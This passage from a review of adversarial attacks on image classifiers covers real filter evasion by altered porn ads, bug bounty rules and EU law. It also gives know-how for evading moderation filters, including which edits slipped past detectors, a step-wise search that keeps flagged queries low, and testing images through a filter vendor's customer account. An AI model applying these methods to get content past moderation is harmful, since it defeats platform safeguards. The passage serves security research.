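This evidence is limited. Few people report successful evasions, and attackers are the least likely to, so an incident database would miss most of them. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would misclassify a well-optimised page with high confidence, so the page would never reach the experts who review doubtful cases. Phishing pages also differ from photographs. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

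More recent work has added little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this instead of reporting a new search.

### Altered pictures in circulation

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is a study of 4,042,698 images that people posted on two Chinese platforms, the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. The researchers collected the images between March and August 2018, looking for pornographic pictures that advertised something, usually a website, an app or a contact number, and that someone had altered to evade filters. Both platforms ban such pictures.

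Their program first looked for text or a QR code, then found the people in the picture and classified each one separately to reduce the effect of noise elsewhere. It kept a picture only if at least one of four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, had missed it. This left 4,353 pictures, or 0.11% of the total (0.09% on Tieba and 0.42% on Weibo).

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 pictures |
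|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combined several alterations. Most of the alterations are the same simple edits that fooled commercial services in laboratory tests (section 4). The pictures count as adversarial images because the intended customers still had to recognise the content.

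All four detectors missed 35.6% of the pictures. That figure overstates how often such edits work, because Yuan and colleagues had already discarded every picture that all four caught. Some of the 4,353 pictures may be false alarms. In a test on 500 pictures, half of them altered advertisements, 91% of the program's hits were correct, but that share could be lower on the platforms, where altered advertisements are far rarer. In the paper's introduction, Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of the finds as confirmed, without explaining how.

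Yuan and colleagues also looked through the pictures they had collected for any with almost invisible changes that evaded all four detectors, and found none. They tested their search program on 200 pictures made with a standard white-box attack on Yahoo's detector, and it caught 196. The search would still have missed pictures with faint changes that fooled only Baidu's filter, the one an advertiser on Tieba would most want to fool.

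The study covers one kind of advertising in one country, eight years ago. In a smaller check of Twitter, the team found six such pictures among 80,000, or less than 0.01%. They think the rates differ because China's stricter censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

Whether a defence is worth using depends partly on how common attacks are. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model is the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks. By the figures in section 9, PuriDefense loses 9.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 53.9 points on attacked ones, so the same calculation gives a threshold of 15% (9.8 / (9.8 + 53.9) ≈ 0.15). If only 0.11% of uploads were attacks, as on the two Chinese platforms, a successful attack would have to do about 170 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify the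 defence. Even that estimate assumes PuriDefense works against heavily edited pictures, which its inventors did not test.

### Has the cheaper option changed?

Computing perturbations takes less effort and expertise now than it did in 2018, which weakens part of the sceptical argument. Someone who can run a published program no longer needs to understand the mathematics. Wu prepared for the Shanghai contest with code he found online (section 7), and O-Attack needs only public surrogate models and a consumer graphics card (section 8).

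Easier computation alone doesn't give attackers a reason to switch to computed perturbations, because adding noise or rotating a picture is easier still. They would have a reason if filters could handle those simple edits, or if people began to notice and report them. The moderation results in section 8 suggest that computed perturbations would then work well against some current models. The sceptics are probably right about what attackers have done so far, but their past behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do against better filters.

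### What a flagged upload costs

Most studies measure the cost of a query attack by the total number of queries. This makes sense for a labelling service that charges the same for every picture. A social media filter is different, because the platform may punish users whose pictures it flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose a different measure:

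cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

They examined published label-only attacks on an ImageNet network, treating the original label as the forbidden one. At least half of each attack's queries would have been flagged, and for the Boundary Attack the share was 84%.

Attackers can reduce this share by searching differently. Many label-only attacks repeatedly look for the decision boundary on a line between an image that the filter accepts and the forbidden original. They usually test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary and repeat, so about half of the tests land on the forbidden side. An attacker who instead moves from the accepted image towards the original in small steps is flagged only once, on crossing the boundary.

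With 1,000 possible positions along the line, the choices are as follows.

| Search | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | About 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | Up to about 63 | 2 |
| Small steps only | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues ran an attack called RayS on 200 images against a commercial detector of indecent pictures, which they don't name. The table gives the number of queries needed to reach a median change of 32/255, which was noticeable but left the content intact. They estimated the number of accounts needed from Meta's published policy, under which seven violations lead to a one-day ban on posting.

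| Attack | All queries | Flagged | Accounts at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS with fewer flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

By total queries, the original attack looks better. By accounts, it costs twice as much.

Reducing flagged queries isn't always worthwhile. The modified version of HopSkipJump needed about 611 flagged queries instead of 953, but its total number of queries rose from under 2,000 to more than 1.1 million. It is therefore better only if one flagged query is worse for the attacker than about 3,300 ordinary ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Meta's and Twitter's rules that a flagged query is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones, so either version could be the better choice.

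Twelve accounts for one picture is a lot compared with the advertisers Yuan and colleagues studied, who used 3,080 Tieba accounts to post 3,395 different pictures. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of those accounts by the end of August 2018. But an attacker can post the same picture many times, and one picture appeared 4,171 times.

The estimate of 12 to 25 accounts applies only when an attacker has to test images on the platform itself. A transfer attack needs no test queries. If the platform buys its filter from a company that sells access to anyone, an attacker can instead test images through an ordinary customer account with that company, where forbidden pictures are normal traffic.

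### What companies accept as a flaw

Companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws, and their rules show when they treat a wrong label as a security flaw. Google (2023) extended its reward programme to AI products and accepts reports of adversarial perturbations if an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and abuse it for malicious use or gain. It excludes cases where the wrong answer "does not pose a compelling attack scenario" or a feasible path to harm.

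Under these rules, making Cloud Vision label a person as a bear (section 3) would earn nothing unless someone relied on that label for security. Getting past a face-recognition login would probably qualify. It is less clear whether getting past a filter for indecent pictures would, because Google's criteria don't define "security control". The word "reliably" also excludes a single lucky picture, so a researcher would need a success rate, which the Shanghai demonstration lacked.

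Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same condition and set rewards from $100 to $13,337, depending on the probability and impact of the abuse. Google has since moved AI flaws into a separate programme. SecurityWeek reports that its top reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the programme has eight categories, including data theft, denial of service and prompt injection. Misclassification is not a separate category, so it is uncertain whether flaws that meet the 2023 condition still earn a reward.

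Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities lists altered inputs as a type of flaw. The rating depends on how the product uses the manipulated answer, so the same wrong label can be serious in one product and trivial in another. Both companies judge an error by its consequences, which most of the tests in earlier sections did not measure.

Researchers have limited permission to test live services. Under Google's abuse rules, they may target only their own accounts and may not run tests that break the law or disrupt other people's data. Uploading altered pictures to one's own Cloud Vision account fits these limits more easily than posting them on a platform where other users would see them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also exempts educational and scientific purposes, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* extends this exception to security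 researchers who report flaws through product feedback buttons. Other providers' terms may differ, and the team that attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition in 2022 asked the company first.

### Standards and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The taxonomy covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks that use scores or only labels, and attacks that transfer between models. It gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary but doesn't require a particular level of robustness.

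Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. It doesn't specify a perturbation size (ε) or a maximum attack success rate, so each provider has to decide what is adequate for its own system and justify the decision.

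The duty depends on a system's purpose. Remote biometric identification is on the Act's high-risk list, while a service that labels holiday photographs is not high-risk merely because it classifies images. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.
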